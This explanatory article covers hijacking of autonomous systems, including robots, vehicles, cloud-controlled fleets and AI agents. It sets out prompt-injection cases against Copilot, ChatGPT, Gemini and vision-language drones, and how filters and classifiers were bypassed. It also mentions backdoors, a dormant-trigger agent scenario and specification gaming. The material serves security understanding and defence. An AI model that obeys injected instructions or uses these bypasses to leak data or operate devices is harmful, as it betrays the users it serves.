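# Hijacking autonomous AI systems and turning them against the people they serve

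## What does it mean to turn an autonomous system against the people it serves?

On 24 May 2024, Daniel Swenson was watching television in Minnesota when his Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuum started to malfunction. The phone app showed that a stranger was using its camera and remote control. Swenson changed the password and restarted the robot, but almost at once it moved again, and a voice yelled racist abuse through its speaker in front of his 13-year-old son. The same day, someone used another Deebot X2 to chase its owner's dog in Los Angeles, according to ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024). The robots moved, filmed and made sounds on command, as their maker had designed them to, but the commands came from attackers instead of the owners.

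Hijacking means that an outsider gains control over what a deployed system does, against the wishes of its owner or users. An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses or reads, decides and acts without a person approving each step. Examples include robot vacuums, delivery drones, self-driving cars and AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) connected to tools, memory and credentials so that it can act as well as answer. Many autonomous systems belong to a fleet, a large number of machines or agents that share software, a supplier or a control service.

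The intruder in Minnesota drove the robot through its remote-control function. An outsider can also leave a machine running by itself and change what it decides. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a test of this on a talking toy robot, carried out by the news site The Verge and the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal. Azdoufal remotely rewrote the memory of a reporter's toy and changed how its language model responded. The toy then told the reporter, without anyone dictating its words, that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. The reporter had bought the toy for the test, so this showed a flaw in a product on sale and was not an attack, but Azdoufal said an attacker could have altered the whole fleet at once.

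### The parts an attacker can reach

Every channel that brings data into an autonomous system is also a possible way in for an outsider. On a robot, these channels are cameras, microphones, distance sensors and radio links. The G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree, accepted setup messages over Bluetooth from anyone nearby, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

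The system's inputs feed into the part that makes decisions, which may be ordinary control software, an AI model or a mixture of the two. An attacker can alter this part's code, its settings or, as with the toy, its stored memory. Someone with access to an AI model's training can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour the model learns in training but shows only when a particular trigger is present.

On a badly designed product, an attacker can also bypass the software that makes decisions and command the motors directly. The security company IOActive and the firm Alias Robotics tested three consumer robots. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports that one of them, a powered exoskeleton worn on the body, obeyed motor commands over Bluetooth from up to 70 metres away without checking who had sent them.

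The last part is outside the house. Most connected robots rely on the maker's cloud service, remote servers that pass commands from the phone app to the machine, and receive new software through an update channel. Before the toy robots, Azdoufal had wanted to steer his own DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that he extracted the security token meant to prove he owned that one device, and the maker's servers accepted it for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He reported the flaw and did not exploit it. The update channel can be just as open. A window-cleaning robot in the IOActive tests accepted any new software because it did not check for a digital signature, a cryptographic code that lets a device verify that an update comes from its maker.

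How many systems a flaw exposes depends on where it is. A weak Bluetooth link exposes the robots within radio range, but a weak cloud service exposes the whole fleet and makes correlated failure more likely, in which many systems fail together from one cause.

A software agent has equivalents of all these parts. Its inputs are the emails, web pages and documents it reads. A language model with a stored memory makes the decisions. Its tools send messages, run code, move money or delete files, and credentials (passwords and digital keys) determine what those tools can access. A company hosts the model and ships updates and plug-ins. ANSI (2026), the American standards body, describes AI agent systems as designed to perceive their environment, make decisions and act without constant human intervention, a description that also fits a robot vacuum cleaner. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a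 paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) describe robots as the arms and legs of a body whose brain could eventually be the AI tools that instruct them.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that an agent's security should be judged by examining the language model and its harness together. The harness is the surrounding software that supplies instructions, memory, tools, credentials and network access, and it limits the damage an agent can do. An agent that can only draft text cannot delete a company's files, whatever malicious instructions it receives. Even a sound model that is only slightly vulnerable to manipulation can do great harm if it has access to everything. For robots, the limit depends on motors and mass rather than credentials, so a hijacked lorry can do far more harm than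 a hijacked vacuum cleaner.

Unlike older machines, agents can confuse their user's instructions with the material they are working on, because a language model receives both as text. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "agent hijacking" as another name for the indirect form of this attack, in which the instructions sit in outside data such as an email or a website. Hijacking in the general sense is broader, since an outsider can also take over an agent with a stolen password or a doctored update.

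### What hijacking is not

At an Ajin USA factory in Alabama, a stopped industrial robot restarted and killed a woman. IOActive cites this accident to argue that a deliberate attack could have the same outcome, which seems right, though attacks and accidents call for different precautions. Accidents happen by chance, but an attacker can wait until someone is standing inside the safety fence, then repeat the attack on every machine with the same flaw. A safety case that relies on several failures being unlikely to coincide does not hold against someone who deliberately causes them.

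An AI system can also do harm in pursuit of a goal that no outsider gave it. A NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, lists this among the risks of AI agents. A model may pursue misaligned objectives or engage in specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while missing its purpose. Vermeer and colleagues likewise name misaligned AI, alongside hostile states, as a possible source of large robot attacks. To a bystander, misalignment and hijacking might look identical, but they need different remedies because the harmful goal has a different origin. Keeping intruders out does not fix a system whose own training went wrong. Backdoors also come from training, but they belong with hijacking because someone put them there on purpose and whoever knows the trigger can use it to take control.

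Misuse by the owner is easier to distinguish from hijacking. A man who spies on his neighbours with his own drone has not hijacked it, because he is the person it is supposed to obey, and his victims are third parties. Vermeer and colleagues make the same distinction between countries. They exclude robots that an enemy state might build and send to war, and consider machines already working in homes, streets and ports, which an attacker might be "one software update or hack away" from commanding.

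Hijacking is harder to define when the person responsible works for the system's maker. An employee who hides an instruction in an update is authorized to change the code, but not to turn the product against the people who bought it. To those buyers the employee is an outsider, so it makes sense to count the result as a hijacking.

### Vulnerability, exploit and payload

Security engineers distinguish three things that people often lump together as "a hack". A vulnerability is a flaw in design or code that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a method or program that uses a vulnerability. The payload is the part of an attack that does the harm, rather than the part that gets in or spreads.

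The Ecovacs vacuums had a well-documented vulnerability. A four-digit PIN was supposed to protect the camera feed and the remote control, but only the phone app checked it, not the robot or the maker's server. Anyone with the technical skill to bypass the app could therefore bypass the PIN. The researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke warned the company, then showed the flaw at a hacking conference in December 2023, five months before the attacks. An exploit would be any working way to skip the PIN check, and the payload in Minnesota was the driving and the shouting.

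How the intruder got in remains uncertain. Ecovacs told Swenson that the likely cause was credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites, and said it had found no evidence of a breach of its own systems. But a stolen password alone should not have given access to the camera, so ABC News suggests that the intruder also exploited the faulty PIN. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

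Distinguishing an exploit from its payload matters because one exploit can carry many payloads. Whoever broke into Swenson's robot chose to make a noise, but could have used the same access to watch silently, since an outsider could switch off the sound meant to warn that someone was viewing the camera. Repairing the vulnerability stops all of these payloads, while blocking only one leaves the others possible.

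There are also standard terms for the harm itself. In *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, a NIST handbook, Souppaya and Scarfone (2013) define malware (malicious software) by the intent to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a victim's data or systems. Confidentiality means that only people with the right to see information can see it. Integrity means that nobody has altered a system's data or behaviour without the right to do so, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. The stranger looking through Swenson's camera broke confidentiality, and the stranger driving the robot broke integrity. In a 2018 laboratory demonstration, IOActive's researchers attacked availability by infecting two models of SoftBank robot with ransomware, which is malware that disables a machine until its owner pays.

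Hijacking is mainly a loss of integrity, so it poses a different danger from data theft. But the three security properties, confidentiality, integrity and availability, grew out of protecting information, and none of them directly covers physical harm to people near the machine. In 2018, IOActive helped develop a separate scoring system for robot vulnerabilities because the standard one left out effects on safety.

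### Entry, spread, disguise and timing

Four classes of attack are common in discussions of hijacking. A zero-click exploit succeeds without any action by the victim, such as opening a link or running a file. A worm is malicious code or text that copies itself from one system to the next without human help. Polymorphic code changes its form with each copy but still does the same thing, so a scanner that looks for a known pattern misses it. A logic bomb is a hidden instruction that stays inactive until a set condition is met, such as a date or a particular message. NIST's *logic bomb* entry adds that someone must have inserted the code intentionally, which rules out ordinary bugs that surface on a certain day.

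Each of these terms describes a different aspect of an attack, so several can apply to the same attack, though lists of threats usually present them as alternatives.

| Class | Question it answers | What the attacker must do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-click exploit | How does the attack get in? | Trick someone into opening or approving something, or obtain a password |
| Worm | How does it spread? | Reach each system separately, or go through a service they share |
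| Polymorphic code | How does it stay unrecognised? | Reuse code that scanners can match once someone has caught a copy |
| Logic bomb | When does it act? | Strike on arrival, or send the order later |

One attack can therefore combine several of them. A logic bomb can travel inside a worm, according to TechTarget's *logic bomb* article, and the worm's code can be polymorphic. In 2013, Souppaya and Scarfone judged that many if not most instances of malware used more than one method of infection or transmission, and they advised organisations not to spend much time sorting incidents into the classic categories. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) takes a similar approach to promptware, its term for prompts engineered to behave like malware. It divides attacks into seven steps, from initial access through persistence and movement between systems to the final action, and treats evasion as part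 of every step. It offers the model as an aid to thinking and does not insist on sharp boundaries. The four questions also overlap, because when a worm enters each new machine without a click, one piece of code determines the answers to two of them.

The researcher Olivier Laflamme demonstrated this on a real product, the Unitree G1 robot, gaining full control from Bluetooth range with no pairing or password. Laflamme called the attack "wormable" because a hijacked G1 could pass it to another one nearby. Whether such a worm would keep spreading depends on its reproduction number, the average number of new systems that each infected system infects before someone cleans it or cuts it off. An outbreak grows if that number is above one and dies out if it is below one. Laflamme tested two robots in one room, which is enough to show that the attack can spread but not to estimate its reproduction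 number. Unitree has since largely fixed the flaw.

Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of the 255 robot-specific records in one database describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network with no login and no action by the user. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched the database on 2 December 2026. The counts cover only published flaws, so they don't show what share of robots in use is exposed.

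Matsuoka points out that an attacker can also reach many machines without a worm, through common distribution or a broadcast message. In the IOActive tests, a robot lawnmower contained login details shared by its whole fleet, and from that one machine the testers reached the maker's message server and 267 connected robots. Nothing known about the Minnesota attack suggests a worm, a disguise or a delay, and the intruder wanted to be noticed.

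The four classes combine easily on paper, but that doesn't show that anyone has combined them in practice. Matsuoka proposes grading the evidence for each step of an attack separately. The grades run from controlled experiments, to flaws observed in real systems or released products, to confirmed compromises outside a laboratory, with bare hypotheses in a separate category. Even proof of every step would not prove that the whole attack works. Matsuoka applies this to a scenario named after "Order 66", the command in the *Star Wars* films that turns an army on its own generals: a dormant instruction sits in widely used AI agents, a later message activates it, and the agents use their legitimate access to destroy data and backups everywhere at once. Researchers have demonstrated the steps separately, but Matsuoka found no public record of a complete attack in the evidence he reviewed, up to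 5 August 2026.

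## How do attackers get control of robots, vehicles and their fleets?

Attackers can target the machine itself, the cloud service that sends it commands, or the updates and components that make up its software. In most of the cases below, the maker had failed to check who was sending a command or which machines that sender had the right to control, so the attack rarely involved breaking a strong defence.

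### Through the machine's own software or radio

In 2015 the journalist Andy Greenberg drove a Jeep Cherokee on a motorway near St Louis while the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of it from a house miles away. They turned on the air conditioning, the radio and the wipers, then disabled the transmission, and the car slowed to a crawl in traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch. They could also steer the car, but only in reverse at low speed. Greenberg had agreed to the demonstration beforehand and described it in *Wired*. It exploited a flaw in a product that was on sale.

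The Jeep's entertainment system had its own mobile phone connection and accepted commands from other devices on the same phone network without a password. This let Miller and Valasek control the radio and the screen, but not the brakes. A separate chip linked the entertainment system to the car's internal network, which carries instructions between dozens of small computers. The chip's original software would not send driving commands, so the pair replaced it with their own version, which the chip installed without checking its source. The computers that run the brakes and the transmission then acted on the pair's commands, because messages on this type of network carry no proof of who sent them. Some of those computers ignored certain commands at speed, which limited what the researchers could do to the brakes and steering. In 2016 they overcame some of these limits, though with a laptop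 plugged into the car.

Miller and Valasek estimated that up to 471,000 vehicles on the road had the flaw. The maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million. The phone company Sprint blocked the attack's route through its network, but owners still had to install new software from a USB stick or have a dealer do it.

Eleven years later, a military robot has a simpler version of the same problem. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes three flaws in a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. The first lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page without a login, watch its cameras, steer it, manage its navigation sensors and send commands, including the emergency stop. The second lets someone with a modified app join a live session without disconnecting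 or alerting the operator. The third lets an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. This last flaw may be the worst for safety, because it could keep the operator from stopping a robot that misbehaves.

According to the advisory, all three flaws require access to the robot's local network, so an internet connection alone is not enough to exploit them. It is unclear how much protection this gives. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE 2025 41108* (2025), an entry on an earlier flaw in the Vision 60, lists a mobile phone connection as well as Wi-Fi among the ways to connect to the robot remotely. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-41109* describes physical ports that accept any device without authentication. Both entries concern older software, and neither shows that an attacker could reach the 2026 flaws through these connections. INCIBE does not list any of the three as exploited.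 Its advisory of 27 July reported no fix, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found that there was still none in December.

A flaw inside a machine can remain even after its maker releases a fix. TechRadar describes a flaw in Universal Robots' factory arms that would let an attacker run commands with full system privileges. The company published a patch, but each customer has to install it, and a factory may be reluctant to stop a production line to do so.

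### Through the maker's cloud service

Before a maker's cloud service passes a command to a machine, it has to check who is connecting (authentication) and what they are allowed to do (authorisation). A service can get authentication right and still fail completely at authorisation.

SharkNinja, the American maker of Shark vacuums, gives each vacuum a digital certificate, a file that proves its identity to the Amazon servers that host SharkNinja's service. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 extracted the certificate from a vacuum he had bought. The servers recognised it as belonging to a Shark vacuum, but SharkNinja had never limited it to controlling that vacuum, so anyone holding it could send commands to others. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes the security tester Edwin Shuttleworth, who called this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation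 failure".

According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, a program on each vacuum ran commands from the cloud service with full control of the operating system. tokay0 used this to take over another of his own vacuums, a different model, and watch its live camera feed. The same access exposed the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

tokay0 also watched the traffic in one Amazon region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers. Of these, 673,816, or 44%, replied to a test message. News reports often give the rounded figure of 674,000, which is easy to misread. It shows that this many vacuums were online and gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature, so it is reasonable to think that the faulty permissions exposed most of them. It does not show that anyone took over 674,000 vacuums. tokay0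 took over only machines he owned, and some of the others might have had software that would not have run his commands.

The figure is also not a worldwide total. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that Amazon keeps its regions separate, so a certificate from one region works only there. An attacker would have needed a certificate from each region to reach the whole fleet. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

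With these caveats, the Shark case shows why the cloud route matters most for attacks at scale. An attacker using Bluetooth has to get within range of every robot, unless the attack can spread from one to the next, as researchers say it can with the Unitree flaws. With faulty cloud permissions, an attacker who buys or steals one machine can attack each additional one by sending one more message. The owner's home network offers little protection because the vacuum itself opens the connection to the maker's servers. The vacuum can't distinguish an intruder's commands from the maker's.

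Other makers have made similar mistakes. DJI's servers accepted one owner's token for thousands of vacuums, and a Unitree cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. The Hookii Neomow, a robot lawnmower that IOActive and Alias Robotics tested, had a cruder fault. The whole fleet shared one login, so the maker's message server could not tell the mowers apart. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues report in *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) that the server's administrator account also still had its factory-set password, and that they could send commands to any of the 267 connected mowers.

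A central service can also make repairs much faster. SharkNinja fixed the problem on its own side on 20 July 2026, and owners did not have to install anything, unlike with the Jeep, whose fix came on USB sticks. But until then, owners could protect themselves only by disconnecting the vacuum. tokay0 says he reported the flaw on 1 March and that the company promised a fix by 10 July but missed that date. The repair came 20 weeks after his report and only days after he published the method. DJI fixed its flaw within weeks, and the researcher who found it received a $30,000 reward.

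### Through an update or a supplier

An update replaces a machine's software, so an attacker who gets the machine to install a fake one controls everything it does afterwards. The machine downloads the update file, checks it, installs it and restarts, and the security of this process depends almost entirely on the check.

The Ecovacs vacuums, whose camera PIN failed to keep strangers out in 2024, also had weaknesses in how they handled updates. In *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported that several product lines downloaded code without checking its integrity and relied on a cryptographic key written into the software, where anyone who takes the software apart may be able to read it. CISA warned that an attacker could send malicious updates to the devices, and listed newer software versions without these flaws.

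GCVE's *CVE-2024-52330* (2025) describes another weakness in the company's vacuums and lawnmowers. The machines did not properly check the server's certificate, so someone positioned between a machine and the server could impersonate the server and read or change the traffic, "possibly modifying firmware updates" (firmware is the software built into a device). These flaws were in products on sale, but neither entry describes a real attack.

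The exoskeleton in the Alias Robotics study illustrates a common mistake in checking updates. Its updates carried only a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents of the file. A checksum can reveal that a file was damaged during download, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature protects better because only someone with the maker's secret key can produce one.

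How far a false update spreads depends on where the attacker inserts it. Someone who intercepts one house's traffic can corrupt the machines in that house. Someone who breaks into the maker's update server, or into the computers its engineers use to build the software, can have the maker deliver the false update to every customer. If the attacker alters the file before the maker signs it, the signature will be valid. An attack through updates can therefore reach as many machines as an attack through the cloud, but it also leaves the attacker's code on the machines after the maker has locked the intruder out.

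Attackers can also tamper with the third-party software that makers build on. In a 2025 proof of concept cited by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Sakib and colleagues targeted SROS 2, a set of security tools for ROS 2, software that many robots run on. They altered a software package so that it copied the secret keys that the parts of a self-driving vehicle use to recognise one another. With those keys, an attacker can send false commands that the vehicle accepts as genuine, even though the encryption works as designed. The demonstration took place in a laboratory, on a research vehicle.

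Suppliers sometimes ship robots with remote access that attackers could use. In 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with an undocumented remote-access service. Such a service may be left over from customer support and need not be malicious, but buyers who do not know about it cannot turn it off.

### How much skill it takes

For a long time, few people understood robot software well enough to attack it, which gave robot makers some protection. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue in their March 2026 paper that AI has removed this barrier. They gave the names of three robots to CAI, an AI agent for security testing. CAI looked for network and radio connections, probed them for weaknesses, and wrote and tried exploits. A human operator guided the work and stepped in when a test reached the makers' servers. The tests uncovered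 38 flaws across the three robots.

| Robot | Flaws | What the testers confirmed | What they inferred but did not carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | Full control of the test machine without a password; access to the fleet's message server | Harm from commands sent to other people's mowers |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | 12 | Bluetooth connections without authentication; access to owners' email addresses and usage histories | A number error in the code that might reverse the motors |
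| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | 16 working commands without a login, including movement, water spray and factory reset | Switching off the suction while the robot is on a window |

The paper makes a weaker claim about the exoskeleton than IOActive's summary of it, which says that strangers could command the motors from up to 70 metres away. In the paper, that figure comes from the data sheet of a radio module in the window cleaner. The researchers found the exoskeleton's 177 commands, some of which control the motors, by taking apart its phone app, and they call the danger to the wearer potential. A device strapped to someone's legs should not accept commands from strangers at any distance, but the paper's main text does not describe a test in which anyone moved a wearer's legs.

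The paper's evidence that AI sped up the work is weaker than its evidence for the flaws. The abstract says that such findings would once have taken months, but the paper itself compares about 7 hours of work with CAI to an estimated 33 hours for experts, which is nearly five times faster. It also notes that these timings are not controlled measurements. A separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours, so these robots were easy targets for competent people even without AI.

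It matters more whether AI lets people without those skills do the same, but this study cannot answer that because security professionals were guiding the tool. A better test would give beginners the tool and a robot and see how far they got. The DJI case provides a little evidence. Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with the company's servers, according to Fortune (2026), but he is a software engineer. AI tools have improved a great deal since these tests, so the 7 hours probably understates what they can do now.

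The authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Alias Robotics develops both CAI and the Robot Immune System, a product for defending robots, and the paper recommends that defences like this one evolve into AI agents. One co-author works for IOActive, which sells security assessments of robots. The authors also assigned the flaws' severity ratings themselves. These are reasons for more caution about the broader claim that AI has transformed the field. They don't make the individual flaws doubtful, since another team with the same three robots could check them.

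IOActive's older work suggests that the basic problem predates AI. In 2017 its researchers found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots, including network services with no login and unsigned updates. The 2026 study found the same kinds of flaws in other companies' products. When the testers tried to report them, Hypershell replied that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports from outside researchers.

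### How common such flaws are

The Robotic Hacking Community's database, which covers drones and AI software as well as robots, gives a broader view than any single test. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker could use 897 of the database's 1,134 assessed records, or 79.1%, over a network or from nearby, for instance by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 required someone to touch the hardware. The 79.1% does not separate long-distance attacks from nearby ones, or robots from drones and AI software.

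For the 255 records specific to robots, the group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127, or 49.8%, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other flaws may also have been fixed, since a maker can repair a cloud service without telling anyone and a small company may never publish a notice. Still, the gap is large and fits the experience of the researchers who reported flaws in the Vision 60 and the exoskeleton.

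The group also judged that 81 of the robot records, or 31.8%, could seriously affect physical safety, which is its own assessment and not a count of injuries or attacks. The security company VicOne helped build the database, and the event listing site CTFtime describes the group's Robotic Hacking Village as the work of researchers from VicOne's LAB R7, so the people rating the danger have ties to a business that sells protection against it. The figure could still be too low, because published records omit flaws that nobody reports. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, for example, decided not to request entries in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for their 38 flaws because they believe the catalogue does little to get products repaired.

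## How can a system be taken over when nobody clicks on anything?

Phones, computers and AI agents process incoming data before anyone sees it. When a message arrives, a phone unpacks the picture inside to show a preview, and a mail server opens attachments to check them for viruses. Both run code on data that a stranger chose. If that code has a flaw, the stranger can exploit it without the recipient opening or approving anything.

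In 2021, an exploit called FORCEDENTRY took over Apple iPhones without their owners clicking on anything. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found it on a Saudi activist's phone and attributed it to the Israeli spyware company NSO Group. A file disguised as an image arrived through iMessage, and the phone processed it automatically. A flaw in the image-handling code then let the attacker install Pegasus, spyware that can read messages and switch on the microphone. Apple released a fix that September. FORCEDENTRY was used against real people, whereas the AI cases below come from researchers testing products or laboratory systems.

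FORCEDENTRY exploited a programming mistake that Apple could correct. AI agents are more exposed because an attacker can hijack them with ordinary language, even if the code around the model works as its programmers intended.

### Why a language model follows text it was only meant to read

A language model receives a single stream of text. The maker's standing instructions, the user's request and the email the user wants summarised all go into it, and the model bases its response on all of it. Developers can label each part, but the labels are also text. Training makes a model more likely to respect them but doesn't guarantee that it will.

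The security company Preamble documented this weakness in May 2022 and reported it to OpenAI, according to *Prompt Injection 2.0* by McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), who work for Preamble. *Prompt Injection 2.0* describes both direct injection, where the attacker types instructions into the system, and indirect injection, which uses outside material such as emails. It also cites tests by Yi and colleagues in which more capable models followed injected text more often. This may be because models that are better at following instructions are also better at following an attacker's instructions.

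In an indirect attack, the attacker sends something the agent will later read, such as an email or a meeting invitation, with an instruction hidden in it. When the agent retrieves it during a routine task, such as summarising the inbox, the instruction enters the same stream of text as the user's request. If the model follows the instruction, it acts with the user's permissions. The attacker needs no password and installs no malware on the user's computer.

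### Assistants that read the office email

In January 2025 the company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak confidential data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past several safeguards. Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the email read like a request to a human colleague and passed. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them.

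A link needs someone to click on it, so the researchers made Copilot put an image in its answer instead, because the chat window loads images automatically. They hid the stolen data in the image's address. The window accepted images only from approved sites, so they routed the request through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024, that also began with an email and gathered data from the inbox, but the user had to click a link to send the data out.

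Microsoft fixed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers did not have to do anything. It reported no known attacks on them. Matsuoka notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which means that it worked on a product in use, not that criminals used it. The researchers achieved data theft by controlling what Copilot did.

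Fixing one version of such an attack may leave another open. The security company Radware found a flaw called ShadowLeak in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that can search a user's Gmail and the web. Hidden text in an email could make the agent collect inbox data and send it to an outside address. Matsuoka points out that the agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might see no trace of it on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

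Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026) describes how the company's researchers then got around the new protection, partly by leaking the data one character at a time. They could also plant instructions in the agent's memory, so that it repeated the theft in later conversations. OpenAI fixed this version in December 2025, the month before Radware published. Radware sells security products and was recruiting customers for one that protects agents, which is a reason to discount its broader claim that conventional defences fail. But the bypass still exposed a weakness in OpenAI's first fix, which had blocked a particular way of getting data out without making the model any less likely to follow the instructions in the email.

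Zenity, another company that sells security for AI agents, found similar weaknesses in several products. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to 'Silent Hijacking,' Security Researchers Warn* (2025) reports on AgentFlayer, a set of attacks that Zenity presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. In one attack, a document uploaded to ChatGPT for a summary made it search the user's Google Drive for secret keys. Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio leaked whole customer databases. Zenity also made Salesforce's Einstein redirect customer communications to an address the attacker controlled.

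OpenAI and Microsoft issued patches, but Zenity says some vendors declined to make changes because the products were working as intended. That is a poor answer for customers, but it describes the problem. The products were supposed to read documents and act on them, so there may have been no faulty code to correct.

In March 2026 Zenity described PleaseFix, a family of flaws in web browsers with a built-in AI agent that can click and type for the user. In Perplexity's browser, Comet, a calendar invitation could lead the agent to read files on the user's computer and send them to an attacker. Perplexity fixed the flaw before Zenity published.

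### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

An attacker can use an assistant connected to a home to operate devices there. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, sent their own Google accounts meeting invitations with instructions hidden in the titles. When they asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events and then thanked it for the answer, it switched on a boiler, turned on the lights or opened the windows in an apartment. The demonstrations used real appliances and a product in public use.

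Google had tried to prevent this. Gemini consists of a central model, called the orchestrator, and specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for home appliances. The calendar agent could not start the home agent, but it passed its results to the orchestrator, including the title of the malicious invitation. The title contained an instruction to wait for the user's next polite reply and then use the home agent, which the orchestrator was allowed to do. When the user thanked Gemini, the boiler came on for no reason the user could see.

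The researchers made Gemini delete calendar events in a similar way. On Android phones, they also made it open Zoom and stream video of the user to a meeting. *The Promptware Kill Chain* breaks the video attack into stages and finds no reconnaissance stage, in which attackers would first use the assistant to explore what it could reach. The attack did require the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. Users can restrict invitations to people they know, but this does not stop a former partner or a coworker, and Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting.

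By their own judgement, the researchers rated ten of their 14 scenarios as high risk or worse. They put the opened windows in the most serious group because someone could photograph the user at home, and rated the danger of a burglar climbing in one level lower. The videos show that the attacks can work, but not how often they do. The researchers also did not carry out every scenario themselves. They took a disinformation attack from an earlier blog post, and they argue that their email theft could be extended into a worm.

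Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In its reply, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them. But it added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected instructions, and said it had deployed these defences to all users before the study came out. The researchers estimate that a suitable set of defences would lower the highest risks to medium. This assumes that an attacker would then need AI expertise, expensive hardware and months of work. They did not test the estimate by attacking the repaired assistant.

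### Does an ordinary question count as a click?

Arguably, few of these attacks are truly zero-click. FORCEDENTRY needed nothing from the phone's owner, but EchoLeak did nothing until an employee asked Copilot a question, ZombieAgent began when the user asked for something like an inbox summary, and the ChatGPT attack in AgentFlayer required the user to upload the attacker's file. Nassi and colleagues partly accept this point and call their own attacks "1/2-click", because the victim has to ask about meetings or emails but probably does so several times a day.

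The criticism is right about the word, because asking a question is an action by the victim, and an attack that waits for one does not strictly qualify. Uploading a stranger's document is also much closer to opening an attachment than to doing nothing. The difference matters in practice too, because an attack that waits for each user to ask something will reach its victims at different times, which gives the system's maker a chance to notice and respond.

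But people also use the term to judge whether caution would have protected them, and the sceptic's case is weaker on this point. Security training can teach employees not to click on suspicious links, but it can't sensibly teach them not to ask what meetings they have tomorrow, because they have the assistant to answer such questions. When an agent runs on a schedule or starts work whenever an email arrives, the employee doesn't need to ask anything.

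### Signs that redirect drones, cars and robots

Robots in public places fit the strict definition better than office assistants do. Once a drone has its task, its camera captures whatever is in view, including text a stranger has put there. Some experimental robots pass their camera images to a vision-language model, a language model that accepts pictures as well as text, and use its answer to decide what to do. A printed sign can then work as a prompt injection, and the attacker needs no connection to the robot's network.

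In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL. They had another AI model suggest short phrases for a sign, tried them on the target model and used a search program to find the most effective combination of phrase and colours. The attacker could not see inside the target model but knew the instructions its operator had given it, which real attackers might have to guess. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on images the researchers had not used to design the sign.

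| Test | Images | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | Simulated | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone looks for a police car | Simulated | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car chooses its next move | Street photographs with the sign added | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle ahead | Photographs from the car's camera, printed sign | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
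| Robot car, sign beside the route | Photographs from the car's camera, printed sign | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

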